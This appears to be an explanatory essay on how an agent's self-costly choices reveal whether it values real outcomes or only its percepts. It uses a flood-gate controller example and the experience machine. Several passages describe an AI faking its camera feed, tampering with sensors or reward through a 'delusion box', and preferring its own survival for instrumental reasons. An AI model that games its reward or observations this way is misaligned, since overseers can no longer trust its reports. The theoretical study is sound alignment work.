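# Using self-costly choices to tell whether an agent values outcomes or its own experience of them

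## Agents, percepts and the question the test is meant to answer

A self-costly choice ends or harms the agent that makes it, or leaves that agent no chance of observing the result. A parent who dies saving a child makes one. So does a donor who sends money to strangers abroad and never learns what became of it. Such choices interest philosophers and AI researchers because they may show whether an agent values the world being a certain way or only the experience of its being that way. Most behaviour is consistent with both. Someone who wants a warm house and someone who only wants to feel warm will both light the stove. But if the only way to heat the house is to stand outside in the snow all night, only the person who wants a warm house should choose to do it.

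How much an observer can conclude from an agent's self-costly choice depends on details that everyday language leaves vague, such as what counts as perceiving a result and how the agent ranks never perceiving anything again. Decision theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns from a numerical signal of success) have exact terms for most of these details.

### The loop between agent and environment

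Suppose a computer controls a flood gate above a town. It has a battery, a motor that moves the gate, a gauge in the river and a camera trained on the houses. The computer is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. At each time step $t$, the agent selects an *action* $a_t$, such as lowering the gate by ten centimetres, and the environment returns a *percept* $e_t$, here a gauge reading and a picture. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) splits the percept into an observation and a *reward*, a number such as 1 for every hour in which an inspector reports dry streets. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) also allows percepts without a reward.

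A *history* is the sequence of actions and percepts up to some time $t$, written $a_1e_1 \ldots a_te_t$. A *policy* is a rule that supplies an action for every history. For example, the controller's policy might lower the gate whenever the last three gauge readings rose. A *prior* is the set of probabilities that an agent, before perceiving anything, assigns to the ways the world might be. The controller might start with a 90% probability that the gate is strong enough for a full flood and a 10% probability that it will buckle. It then updates these probabilities as it receives percepts. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau represent the possible environments as computer programs, and the agent discards every program whose output doesn't match its observations so far.

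The boundary between an agent and its environment is partly a matter of convention. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment, as do a person's muscles and sense organs. By this rule, the controller's camera is part of the environment, like the gate and the river, so the controller's actions may be able to alter the camera as well as the gate.

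The loop is an idealisation that leaves out the possibility of damage to the agent, which a self-costly choice requires. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. The standard loop describes Alexei. Nothing that happens in the game can damage him, so a theorist who wants an agent that can die has to add death to the model separately. Martin and colleagues do so by letting the percepts stop. Their policy takes as input only histories that end in a percept, so when no percept arrives, the agent has no next action and the loop halts. A real flood-gate controller is in Emmy's position because water can damage its circuits.

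### Reward and utility

Reinforcement learning researchers often adopt what *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the reward hypothesis, which says that one can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a received reward. Taken literally, this makes every objective about percepts, because the agent receives the reward as part of a percept. The chapter advises designers to set up the reward so that an agent that maximises it also does what they want.

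A *utility function* is more general. It attaches a number to each outcome, whatever outcomes happen to be, and *expected utility* is the average of those numbers weighted by probability:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent performs act $A$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella. Rain has probability 0.6. Carrying the umbrella means staying dry but encumbered, worth 5 either way. Leaving it means getting wet (worth 0) or walking dry and free (worth 10), so its expected utility is $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$, and the walker should take the umbrella. Change the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8, which keeps their order, and leaving it wins by 4.4 to 4. When outcomes are uncertain, then, a bare ranking of them does not fix the choice. The sizes of the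 gaps count too.

This theory doesn't require preferences to be selfish. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a man who would rather sacrifice his own life than let his child die. He assigns a higher utility to the outcome in which he is dead and the child is alive. He computes the expected utility before he acts, so he doesn't have to be alive afterwards for that outcome to count in his choice.

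Formal work on agents usually treats outcomes as histories. Ring and Orseau assign every history a utility between 0 and 1. Wyeth and Hutter start from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises expected reward across all computable environments, though no computer could run it. They allow any continuous utility function over histories in place of AIXI's sum of rewards. Their most general version includes histories that stop after finitely many steps.

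### Four things a utility function can be about

Xu and Hubinger's *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* divides the loop between agent and environment into four kinds of object: states of the environment, observations, internal states of the agent, and actions. Four maps connect them. The environment's state produces an observation, the observation changes the agent's internal state, the internal state determines an action, and the action changes the environment. A utility function can be defined over any of the four kinds of object.

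An environment-based agent assigns utility to states of the environment. The standard example is a machine that maximises the number of paperclips in the universe, and a human example is a utilitarian who gives no weight to their own welfare. An observation-based agent assigns utility to what it senses. Xu and Hubinger's examples include a game-playing program that values seeing a high score, and a person who would enter the experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies whatever experiences its user wants. An internal-based agent values its own internal state, such as happiness or inner peace. An action-based agent values doing something, regardless of the outcome. Their example is twitch-bot, which has no sensors or memory and gets utility from twitching, but they also put some deontologists (people who judge acts by rules) in this class. An agent can also combine these types, like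 a utilitarian who accepts a few absolute prohibitions.

This report uses *world-based objective* to mean environment-based utility, and *percept-based objective* to cover utility over observations and over the experiences they give rise to. Action-based utility is neither, and it will recur as a rival explanation.

An earlier essay, *Locality of goals*, makes the same division and credits it to a conversation with Hubinger. The essay orders goals by how far from the system one must look to check them. Checking "my sensor reads 23" means looking only at the sensor, checking "this room is at 23 °C" means looking around the room, and checking "nobody anywhere dies of cancer" means looking everywhere. The essay also borrows a point about thermostats from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The same device, connected to other inputs and outputs, will regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a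 train, so it is odd to credit it with a goal about heat.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, argues that an agent can have goals about the world, though such goals might seem to be only about percepts because the agent has access only to its percepts and its own states. He gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight as he writes. He believes that they are in the kitchen and, since he hears nothing, that they are resting. Their happiness is one of his motives, and he judges it to be reasonably high without observing it. He uses observations as evidence, but he evaluates his model of the dogs rather than the observations themselves.

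Hibbard turns this into a two-step definition. From its history $h$ the agent infers the most probable model of its environment, $q_0$. It then computes utility from what the model implies about the hidden course of events, $z$:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Suppose the camera fails during a flood, and the controller's model assigns a 90% probability that the gate held and saved 100 houses and a 10% probability that it saved none. The utility is then 90, even though the controller has no picture of any house. However, before the agent has learned anything, the designer must describe houses well enough for the description to match something in the model the agent later learns. Hibbard accepts that this will not work in arbitrary environments.

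### When the world and the view of it coincide

Xu and Hubinger remark that many toy agents could be either environment-based or observation-based. In those cases the map from states to observations is one-to-one, so each state produces a different observation. For example, a chess program that sees the whole board has a different view for each position. Any utility function over positions is therefore also a utility function over views of the board, and no behaviour could distinguish the two.

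The condition can be weaker than that. Two states can produce the same percept without causing a problem if the agent values them equally. For example, if the camera can't distinguish a red door from a green one, the picture still shows how many houses are standing. The problem arises when two states that differ in value produce the same percept, because a utility function over pictures must then assign them the same number, which a utility function over houses need not do.

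The sensors also have to report accurately, and *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) provides a notation for this. A principal, such as a chess judge, looks at the state $s$ and issues an inner reward $\check r$, which is 1 if the agent has won, −1 if it has lost and 0 otherwise. The agent receives only $r = d_s(\check r)$, where $d_s$ represents the effect of the equipment's state on the signal. When $d_s$ leaves the signal unchanged, $r$ equals $\check r$, so maximising one maximises the other. When the agent has altered its sensor to always report 1, $d_s$ returns 1 even for a loss.

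An agent's behaviour also depends on what it believes. Xu and Hubinger point out that an observation-based agent that does not know it can fool its sensors will act just as an environment-based agent does. An honest record is therefore weak evidence that an agent is environment-based if the agent never realised it could fool its sensors.

### Three kinds of test

To tell the two objectives apart, an experimenter has to break the link between what happens and what the agent perceives. There are three ways to do it.

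After a *self-ending choice*, the agent receives no percepts and takes no actions. A familiar example is a parent who dies for their child. Predicting how a percept-based agent will choose in such cases depends on the numerical value it assigns to a history that has ended.

In an *unobserved-outcome choice*, the agent, like the donor, survives but never learns the result. This avoids the question of how to value death. If giving and keeping the money otherwise led to the same later percepts, a purely percept-based agent would be indifferent between them, so even a small loss that it does perceive, such as having slightly less money, should tip it towards keeping the money.

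In an *appearance choice*, one option produces a real result and another produces percepts that falsely indicate that result. Ring and Orseau formalized this with a "delusion box", a device between the environment and the agent that applies a function $d$ to each observation. The agent chooses $d$ as part of its action, and $d$ leaves observations unchanged until the agent intervenes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar case, in which an agent uses fake observations to fool the program that computes its reward.

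### The flood-gate controller

When a flood is coming, 100 houses are at risk, and the battery is nearly flat, the controller has three options.

- **A.** Spend the last of the power closing the gate. This ends the controller. The gate has nine chances in ten of holding and saving all 100 houses, and otherwise saves none, so A saves 90 in expectation.
- **B.** Close the gate part of the way and stay on. This saves 40 houses, and the camera shows 40 saved.
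- **C.** Stay on, leave the gate open and feed the camera a picture of 100 houses saved. This saves none.

One utility function counts houses saved. Another counts houses the controller sees saved, with nothing seen counted as 0.

| Option | Houses saved | Houses seen saved |
|---|---|---|
| A: close the gate and end | 90 | 0 |
| B: stay on, save some | 40 | 40 |
| C: stay on, fake the picture | 0 | 100 |

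The options rank A, B, C on the first count and C, B, A on the second. The choice between A and B is a self-ending choice, and the choice between B and C is an appearance choice. A would instead give an unobserved-outcome choice if it permanently burned out the camera and gauge but left the controller running. The numbers in the table would stay the same.

The question for any self-costly choice is which utility functions would have led the agent to choose differently, given what it believed about its options and the value it assigns to a history that has stopped.

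A small case shows how much the second half of that question matters. Xu and Hubinger imagine an environment with one switch that an agent can flip or leave alone. If an optimal agent always flips it, they infer that the agent is not purely environment-based, because an agent that preferred "on" would leave the switch alone once it was on. This inference holds only if the agent prefers one position to the other and its preference stays the same from step to step. An agent indifferent between the positions could keep flipping the switch forever.

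The flood gate example depends on similar assumptions. If the controller picks A when all three options are open, an observer can rule out the number of houses seen as what the controller values, provided the controller expected A to end its own operation, knew that the fake picture would work, and valued a stopped history at less than 100. If C is unavailable, the last condition is stricter, because any value above 40 would also make A better than B for a controller that values houses seen. If the controller picks C, the observer can rule out the number of houses saved, provided the controller understood that the picture would be false.

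Neither utility function selects B from the three options. But a controller that counted only houses both saved and seen to be saved would score the options 0, 40 and 0, and so would choose B. A controller with an action-based utility for closing the gate fully whenever the river is high would choose A, even if the town were empty.

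## What a self-costly choice is supposed to prove

Suppose the flood-gate controller takes option A and spends the last of its power closing the gate. An observer concludes that it values houses rather than pictures of houses. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The controller expects the act to end it.
2. It expects no percepts afterwards.
3. It expects the act to produce a result in the world.
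4. It gains nothing perceptible from the act before it ends.
5. It chooses the act because of the result.

If all five are true, the controller acts for the sake of something it never expects to perceive, so its objective must depend at least partly on the state of the world.

### What fails if a premise is false

Most of these premises are about what the agent believes, so an observer can't check them from the outcome alone. If a purely percept-based controller didn't know its battery was nearly flat and had no way to fake the picture, it would end itself by mistake. It would close the gate completely because it would expect to see 90 houses standing afterward, on average, compared with 40 if it closed the gate partway. Similarly, a soldier who covers a grenade he thinks is a dud doesn't believe he is risking anything.

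An agent can expect to end without expecting its percepts to stop. The controller may expect engineers to arrive in the morning, fit a new battery and show it the town. A religious believer may expect to die and then see heaven. For either of them, the act is closer to an investment than a sacrifice.

An objective about the world can explain a choice only if the agent expects the choice to affect the world. If the controller believes the gate has jammed, it expects that running the motor will save nobody. If it runs the motor anyway, the observer has to look for another explanation, such as a fault or a wish to stop operating.

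An agent can also receive its reward before the choice harms it. The designers could send the controller a reward of 1,000 the moment it issues the command to close the gate fully. A controller that cared only about reward would then issue the command, because the reward would outweigh the flat battery a minute later.

The last premise is the hardest to check, because an agent can foresee a result and still act for a different reason. A soldier may know that covering the grenade will save his friends, but cover it because the army trained him to. The obvious check is to change the result while keeping the act the same, for instance by emptying the town to see whether the controller still closes the gate.

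A little algebra shows how the premises about percepts work together, and also that they are not quite enough. Let $v$ be the value that a purely percept-based agent places on everything it would perceive if it refused. Let $b$ be the value of what it perceives between accepting and ending, and $d$ its value of death. Finally, let $p$ be the probability it assigns to perceiving again afterwards, and $R$ the value of those later percepts. The agent accepts only if

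$$b + (1-p)\,d + p\,R \;\ge\; v$$

If the agent gains nothing beforehand, $b$ is zero, and if it expects no later percepts, $p$ is zero. The condition then reduces to $d \ge v$, so the inference also needs the flood example's assumption about death. In that example, $d$ is 0, and $v$ is 40 if the controller couldn't fake the picture. Even a very weak belief can create an exception. With those numbers, a 1% chance of a restart worth 5,000 contributes 50, which is more than 40, so the percept-based controller closes the gate.

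Even when all its assumptions hold, the inference shows only that the agent's objective includes something beyond its percepts, not which part of the world that is. Closing the gate saves the houses, but it also keeps the road dry and leaves the gate closed. A controller whose objective was any one of these outcomes might make the same choice.

### Can an agent value anything besides its percepts?

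Some people think that the conclusion must be false whatever the agent does, because no agent could have a world-based objective. Peter de Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, sets out an argument of this kind in order to refute it. It starts from the claim that the state of an agent's mind "screens off" the outside world from its decisions. Once we know everything about a driver's state of mind, for example, learning whether the traffic light is really red tells us nothing more about whether the driver will brake. In symbols,

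$$P(\text{decision} \mid \text{mind}, \text{world}) = P(\text{decision} \mid \text{mind})$$

On this argument, only the mind affects the decision, so the input to a utility function must be a state of mind, and an agent can only choose between experiences it anticipates. Someone who would die to save others must therefore expect a burst of satisfaction just before death that outweighs the rest of their life.

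De Blanc accepts the premise about screening off and denies that the conclusion follows. An agent that calculates expected utility does all its predicting and averaging inside its present mind. But each predicted future contains many things, and the agent's own predicted mind is only one of them. Let $f$ be a possible future and $m(f)$ what the agent would experience in it. The argument assumes that the agent must calculate

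$$\sum_f P_A(f)\,u(m(f))$$

when nothing prevents it from calculating

$$\sum_f P_A(f)\,U(f)$$

where $U$ may count people, ice cream cones or anything else in the future $f$. Preferences of the second kind still satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the consistency conditions under which an agent's choices between gambles amount to maximising expected utility. The mistake, as de Blanc diagnoses it, is to confuse the mind that does the calculating with the future minds that appear in the calculation.

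When the flood-gate controller evaluates option A, it stores the number 90 in its own memory, and that number affects its decision only because it is stored there. But the number is an estimate of how many houses will be standing in futures where the controller no longer works.

One reader of the essay objected that an agent has access only to sense data, so it would have to reconstruct the world from its percepts before it could apply a utility function to it. The reader inferred that every world-based utility function an agent can compute is really a kind of percept-based one. This is partly right. Hibbard's definition, which scores the hidden course of events using a model learned from the history, produces a number that depends only on the history, but that number is an estimate. Two towns could give the controller exactly the same percepts up to the moment it ends, even if the gate holds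 in the first and buckles in the second. The controller would estimate 90 in both, although the true value is 100 in the first and 0 in the second. It makes this estimate from percepts it already has, so it doesn't need to receive any more.

Another reader objected that de Blanc had not refuted percept-based utility, since an agent could consistently care only about the number of paperclips in its field of vision. That is correct, but de Blanc was arguing against the claim that agents *must* be like this. If both kinds of agent are possible, we need evidence to tell which kind a given agent is, and self-costly choices can provide some.

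An agent has to state a world-based objective in terms of its model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) points out that the objective may no longer be well defined if the agent replaces that model with a better one. For example, a controller whose model contains "houses" might later adopt one that contains only walls, roofs and loads. It would have to work out what its old goal meant in the new terms before it could plan. This makes the fifth premise harder to apply, because the result the agent acts for may have no stable description.

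### The soldier and the grenade

This dispute is an old one in moral philosophy, where it concerns *psychological egoism*. *Psychological Egoism* (Feinberg, 1978) defines this as the doctrine that nobody can ultimately desire anything except their own self-interest. On this view, people may want others to be happy, but only as a means to their own happiness. In the most common form of the doctrine, which Feinberg attributes to Jeremy Bentham, the only ultimate desire is for one's own pleasure, so every human objective is percept-based.

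Other forms do not. A person might want power or virtue, and care about really having it rather than feeling as if they did. Such desires are both self-regarding and world-based. A world-based objective can also be cruel. Feinberg credits Joseph Butler, the eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher, with noticing that malice can be as disinterested as benevolence. People have ruined themselves to injure an enemy. A bomber who dies to kill strangers may satisfy all five premises just as well as a parent who dies for a child, so a self-costly choice does not prove altruism in the ordinary sense.

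Feinberg argues that the usual arguments for egoism are mostly confused. One argument is that because all my actions come from my own motives, I must always be seeking something for myself. But the premise is a tautology, since nobody acts on someone else's motives, so it doesn't show what those motives aim at. De Blanc makes the same point about calculations. Another argument is that because people usually feel pleasure when they get what they want, pleasure must be what they wanted. Feinberg answers with William James's example of an ocean liner, which burns coal throughout its voyage even though burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage.

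Butler also gave a more ambitious reply, which Feinberg illustrates with a story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln stops a coach to pull some piglets out of the mud, then tells his companion that he did it selfishly, for his own peace of mind. But the rescue would hardly have given him peace of mind if he didn't already care what happened to the pigs, so his pleasure seems to presuppose a desire for something other than pleasure.

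According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002), an egoist can agree that Lincoln must have wanted something in particular but deny that it was the pigs' welfare. Perhaps he wanted to be the one who rescued them, which would satisfy a self-regarding desire for power. Butler's reply is weaker still for artificial agents. The flood-gate controller receives its reward for dry streets because its designers arranged it, whether or not it had any earlier interest in streets, so reward from helping is no evidence that such an agent already wanted to help.

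Butler's argument therefore doesn't refute egoism. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect the people around him is harder for egoists to explain, because it is unclear what he could gain. Egoists have several answers, most of which deny one of the five premises or the extra assumption about death.

**He was satisfied beforehand.** Perhaps the soldier felt a moment of satisfaction so intense that it was worth the rest of his life. De Blanc thinks this is psychologically unrealistic and suspects, though he admits he has no good reference, that brains cannot register that much pleasure. Arithmetic supports his doubt. If the fuse lasts four seconds and the soldier could otherwise expect forty more years, those four seconds would have to be over 300 million times as pleasant per second as the life he gives up. That figure assumes he values all future seconds equally. It would be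 much lower if he hardly cared about next year, or if he expected to be miserable.

A commenter on de Blanc's essay offered a subtler version. At the moment of choice, the soldier may find it more painful to stop seeing himself as brave than to die. This explanation requires only a strong feeling at that moment, not an enormous pleasure, so it can hold even though the fuse leaves him only seconds. To decide whether the feeling is his goal or just the way his concern for the others moves him, we would have to know what he would do if he could keep his good opinion of himself without saving anyone, and we can't learn that from the act alone.

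**He was avoiding guilt.** The soldier may have believed that he couldn't live with himself if he let the others die. In the formula, guilt lowers $v$, the value of what he would perceive if he refused, until death looks better. The same encyclopedia article objects that nothing suggests this explains every case, and that a person who feels guilty may already want to do right for its own sake. The guilt would also have to be very bad. Years of remorse mixed with marriage, work and grandchildren could still be better than death, in which case a percept-based soldier should choose to live with the remorse.

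One of de Blanc's readers removed guilt altogether by asking whether you would kill someone for $100 if a drug would then erase your memory of it, so that you could never find out. A person who honestly answers no is not avoiding remorse, because they would feel none. But other readers noticed that saying no requires no sacrifice and makes a good impression, so a hypothetical answer is much weaker evidence than an actual choice.

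**He expected an afterlife.** In the New World Encyclopedia's version of the case, the soldier might believe that heaven will reward him tenfold. This denies the second premise, and as the earlier calculation showed, a faint belief is enough if the expected reward is large. The encyclopedia answers that this explanation may be right for many soldiers without being right for all. This is a fair answer to the claim that *nobody* sacrifices himself for others, but it is much less useful to an observer who wants to know about one particular soldier and cannot ask him what he believed.

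**He had learned to care.** Infants may start with only self-regarding desires, then discover that helping others brings them rewards, and eventually help for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article treats this as a concession by egoists rather than a defence of egoism. If the soldier now wants to save his friends, that is what he wants, even if he would never have wanted it without years of praise for helping. Egoists would still have to show that such desires fade once helping stops being rewarded.

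In *Unto Others*, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson draw a general lesson from replies like the first two. According to Brunero's *Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations*, they hold that social psychology has not been able to prove that altruism exists, because an egoist can always invent an "internal reward" to explain a kind act, such as a warm feeling or escape from guilt or painful memories. Psychologists have tried to exclude such rewards one at a time with experiments on helping, but Sober and Wilson look to evolution instead.

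Sober and Wilson argue that natural selection, which strongly favors reliable parenting, probably gave parents a direct concern for their children. A purely egoistic parent helps a crying child only if the parent believes that the child is in distress, the belief hurts, and the parent expects helping to stop the hurt. Any of these steps can fail. A parent who directly wants the child to do well depends on fewer steps, and a parent with both mechanisms has a backup. The encyclopedia article lists several weaknesses in this argument. Evolution doesn't always provide backups; people have only one liver, for example. It often works through feelings, as when fear makes us run from danger. And a direct desire could be reliable but weak, so that a parent who had it would help less than one who was really hurt by a child's crying. The argument therefore gives some reason, though not a strong one,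 to expect that people have world-based objectives before we see them make any sacrifice.

Egoists can also adopt a weaker claim. Gregory Kavka's "predominant egoism" holds that people act unselfishly only rarely, typically when the cost is small or the beneficiaries are friends and family. A soldier who falls on a grenade to save others can disprove a claim about everybody, but he can't refute predominant egoism, because it allows for exceptions and a single case doesn't show how common they are.

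Refuting egoism is also not enough to establish what the controller's observer wanted to establish. If we could ask the soldier, he might say that he wanted to save lives or that it was his duty. Either answer would count against egoism. But a soldier who acts purely from duty, and would cover the grenade even if he knew that everyone else was already safe, fails the fifth premise because his objective is about his act.

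### Overvold's puzzle

The egoist's last reply is that the soldier did what he most wanted to do, so he must have been pursuing his own interest. But if self-interest means satisfying whatever desires one has, every deliberate act is self-interested, and calling the soldier's act self-interested is uninformative. He would be exactly as selfish as a man who pushes someone else onto the grenade. Most egoists want a theory that observation could in principle refute, so they should reject this definition of self-interest.

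However, many philosophers who were not egoists had adopted almost the same view in their theories of welfare, on which what is good for a person is what that person would most want if fully informed. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, pointed out that these theories make self-sacrifice impossible. A self-sacrifice has to be voluntary, informed, and against the agent's own interest. But if an act is voluntary, it is what the agent most wants, and if it is also informed, it is best for the agent according to these theories.

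Overvold's example is a father of four who is not rich but has a large life insurance policy. More than anything, he wants his sons to attend an expensive college. He kills himself, makes it look like an accident, and the sons go to college and live happily. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood 2011) adds what would have happened if he had lived. His sons would have had decent but less rewarding lives, and he would have felt guilty at times, got over it, and had a long and satisfying life. He knew all this when he chose. It seems obvious that he sacrificed himself, yet the theory implies that he did what was best for him. The added details also rule out the reply about guilt, because guilt would not have kept him from having a good life.

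Overvold's solution is to count as relevant to self-interest only desires that can't be satisfied at a given time unless the agent exists at that time. The father's wish to eat a good dinner tomorrow counts, because he can't eat dinner tomorrow without existing tomorrow, but his wish that his sons attend college doesn't, because they can do so after he is dead. Staying alive was in his interest, judged by the desires that count, but he wanted something else more, so he could sacrifice himself.

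This boundary is close, but not identical, to the one between percept-based and world-based objectives. A desire to really be running a company can be fulfilled only if the agent exists, so it counts towards self-interest, although it is about more than experience. A desire for fame after death doesn't count, because it can be fulfilled when the agent no longer exists. Someone who died for posthumous fame would therefore be making a sacrifice by Overvold's definition. He would also have a world-based objective, though few people would call him selfless.

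Richard Brandt, whose theory had been one of Overvold's targets, accepted the puzzle but not the solution. In *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, he calls the restriction counterintuitive and rejects the desire theory of welfare altogether. Heathwood objects to the restriction on similar grounds. If a fan's strongest desire tonight is for their team to win, and it does, the night has gone well for them in at least that respect, even though the team could have won without them. The same goes for parents and their children's success.

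But Heathwood thinks a desire theory can do without the restriction. In his view, the trouble comes from asking which life a person prefers at the moment of choice. He would instead add up how far each possible life satisfies the desires the person has during it. The father's longer life contains decades of satisfied desires, many of which he doesn't have yet. By this measure, it can easily be better for him than the short one, even though he prefers the short one now.

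To show that a well-informed person can prefer a life that satisfies fewer of their own desires, Heathwood imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan two lives. In the first, she lives in decadence, as she wants to, and doesn't mind that everyone else is miserable. In the second, she toils and hates it, and no longer cares that everyone else flourishes. A benevolent Samaritan chooses the second life. Her choice doesn't involve death, but it is striking evidence of a world-based objective because she will get no pleasure from the result, and it won't satisfy any wish she still has.

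In *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) finds Heathwood's account right but incomplete, because it places the whole loss from a sacrifice in the future. Someone who spends a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution may feel they are acting against their strongest present desires. Mariqueo-Russell explains this by denying that desires always motivate in proportion to their strength. The person can act on the weaker desire to help, and is worse off because a stronger desire goes unsatisfied.

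One can also dispute Overvold's definition of self-sacrifice. If self-sacrifice means giving up something central to oneself, such as one's life, and doesn't have to leave one worse off on balance, then an act can be a sacrifice and still be in the agent's interest, so the puzzle doesn't arise.

The puzzle matters to someone observing a self-costly choice because it shows that the agent's own utility function can't measure the cost. An agent that maximises expected utility always takes the option with the highest expected utility, so none of its choices is costly by that measure. One of de Blanc's readers pointed out that any decision procedure maximises *some* utility function, for example one that assigns 1 to following the procedure and 0 to departing from it. The cost therefore has to be a loss of something we can identify without looking at what the agent chose, such as its later percepts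 or its existence. If Mariqueo-Russell is right, we should also be careful about inferring the strength of a desire from a single act, since the leafleter wants cleaner air, but perhaps not as much as they want to be in the park.

### Why accepting tells more than refusing

Suppose the controller refuses option A and closes the gate only part of the way, saving 40 houses when it could have saved 90 in expectation. A controller that wanted to save as many houses as possible could make the same choice. If another flood is coming in spring, and a controller that stays on would save 60 more houses then, refusing saves 100 in total. The refusal therefore doesn't show that the controller cares only about what it sees.

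The same reasoning applies to most world-based goals, because an agent can usually do more for its goal if it still exists. Theorems about reinforcement learning agents make versions of this claim precise. A soldier who doesn't cover the grenade may be thinking of his children at home, or of the next attack. Survival is also useful to an agent that wants pleasant percepts. Since both kinds of agent usually have reason to refuse a self-costly choice, a refusal is weak evidence of which kind an agent is.

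Bayes' rule shows the size of the difference. Take an observer who begins by thinking it equally likely that an agent is world-based or percept-based. Suppose that 10% of world-based agents would accept a certain self-ending choice and that 1% of percept-based agents would, perhaps because they expect an afterlife or are in pain. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. If the agent accepts, the probability that it is world-based rises from 50% to

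$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.01} \approx 91\%$$

If it refuses, the probability falls only to

$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.99} \approx 48\%$$

Refusal becomes informative when survival would do nothing for the goal. If 95% of world-based agents would accept in such a case, and still only 1% of percept-based ones, then a refusal lowers the probability that the agent is world-based from 50% to about 5%. Such a case is hard to build. Telling the controller that the town will scrap it tomorrow and install an equally good replacement removes its reason to save itself for the next flood. But it also leaves a percept-based controller with few percepts to lose by ending tonight, so even a slight attraction to option A could tip it into accepting. A better offer would be a long retirement with a camera trained on a pleasant, dry town and no motor to control. Closing the gate would then mean a great loss for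 a controller that wanted good views, while one that wanted to save houses would have no reason to survive.

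## Choosing between a real result and the appearance of one

A choice between a real result and the appearance of one doesn't depend on how an agent ranks being dead, because the agent survives either way. The American philosopher Robert Nozick described the best-known example in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Neuropsychologists offer to float you in a tank, with electrodes on your brain, and give you any experiences you like. You could seem to write a great novel or make a friend, and while in the tank you would believe it was really happening. Nozick asked whether you should plug into this "experience machine" for life, and he presumed that most people would say no.

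Nozick was attacking hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person who lives it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the strongest version of his argument is that most people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is valuable. That explanation is disputable, but we don't need it to find out what people's objectives are. Someone who turns down better percepts in favour of true ones seems to want something besides percepts, whether or not getting it is good for them.

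This difference in purpose affects which answers count as mistakes. Some people refuse the machine because they have responsibilities to others. Nozick told readers to ignore this reason, since everyone else can have a machine too, so the encyclopedia treats such answers as a failure to follow the instructions. That is fair in a study of well-being. But a father who stays out because his children need him is showing concern for his children, or at least for his duty to them, and an appearance choice is supposed to detect concern for the children themselves.

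Other reasons for refusing don't show whether you value outcomes or your own experience of them. If you suspect that the machine will break down, refusing may be the best way to get pleasant experiences. You might also refuse because the thought of plugging in is horrible, much as some people put off going to the dentist. You would then be avoiding a bad experience now but missing many good ones later. The philosopher Ben Bramble worries that a machine able to hide its own existence from you might have to replace your consciousness with a different one, in which case plugging in would be a self-ending choice after all.

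### Two pills

A commenter on *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, de Blanc's essay against the claim that agents can care only about their percepts, proposed a simpler case. Your best friend is dying. If he swallows pill A, he will recover, but he will release a pheromone that convinces you for the rest of your life that he died, and you will never meet him again. If you swallow pill B, he will die, but you will always believe that he is well and living on another planet, and you will occasionally hallucinate a pleasant conversation with him. The commenter presumes that you will choose pill A.

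A chooser who cared only about percepts would take pill B, because it replaces years of grief with years of agreeable conversation and they never discover the truth. This is a cleaner test than Nozick's because the rest of the chooser's life stays as real as it was, and they lose their friend's actual company either way. Attachment to how things are now therefore gives them little reason to prefer either pill.

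Choosing pill A has other possible explanations too. You might be following a rule against letting friends die, or you might be unable to bear the minute between deciding on pill B and swallowing it. Another commenter replied that if you couldn't distinguish the hallucinated friend from the original, the hallucination would be just as sapient as the original. Pill B would then create a person as well as a pleasant belief, so someone who cared about the world might have a reason to take it. A cruder deception, such as forged letters from the other planet, would avoid this problem because it would keep you happy without anybody having to simulate a mind.

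### Starting inside the machine

Surveys have tested Nozick's prediction. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports a survey in which first-year philosophy and marketing students each read one of seven versions of the story. Of the 79 who read Nozick's own version, 66 (84%) chose reality. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that conflicted with the story, such as a fear of malfunction. In a 2018 study by Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality either rejected part of the story or added something to it, compared with 39% of laypeople.

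A more serious problem with the 84% is that reality in Nozick's story is also where you already live, so a person who simply dislikes change will refuse. To separate dislike of change from a preference for reality, de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the starting point. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells the story, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like him to unplug you. De Brigard used three groups of 24 students. He gave the first group no details about the life outside, told the second that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and told the third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

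A little algebra shows why the reversal helps. Let $w$ be the weight a person gives to living in reality, $s$ their attachment to the life they have now, and $g$ the extra enjoyment they expect from the machine. In Nozick's version, they choose reality if

$$w + s > g$$

In the reversed version, their attachment counts on the machine's side, so they choose reality only if

$$w > g + s$$

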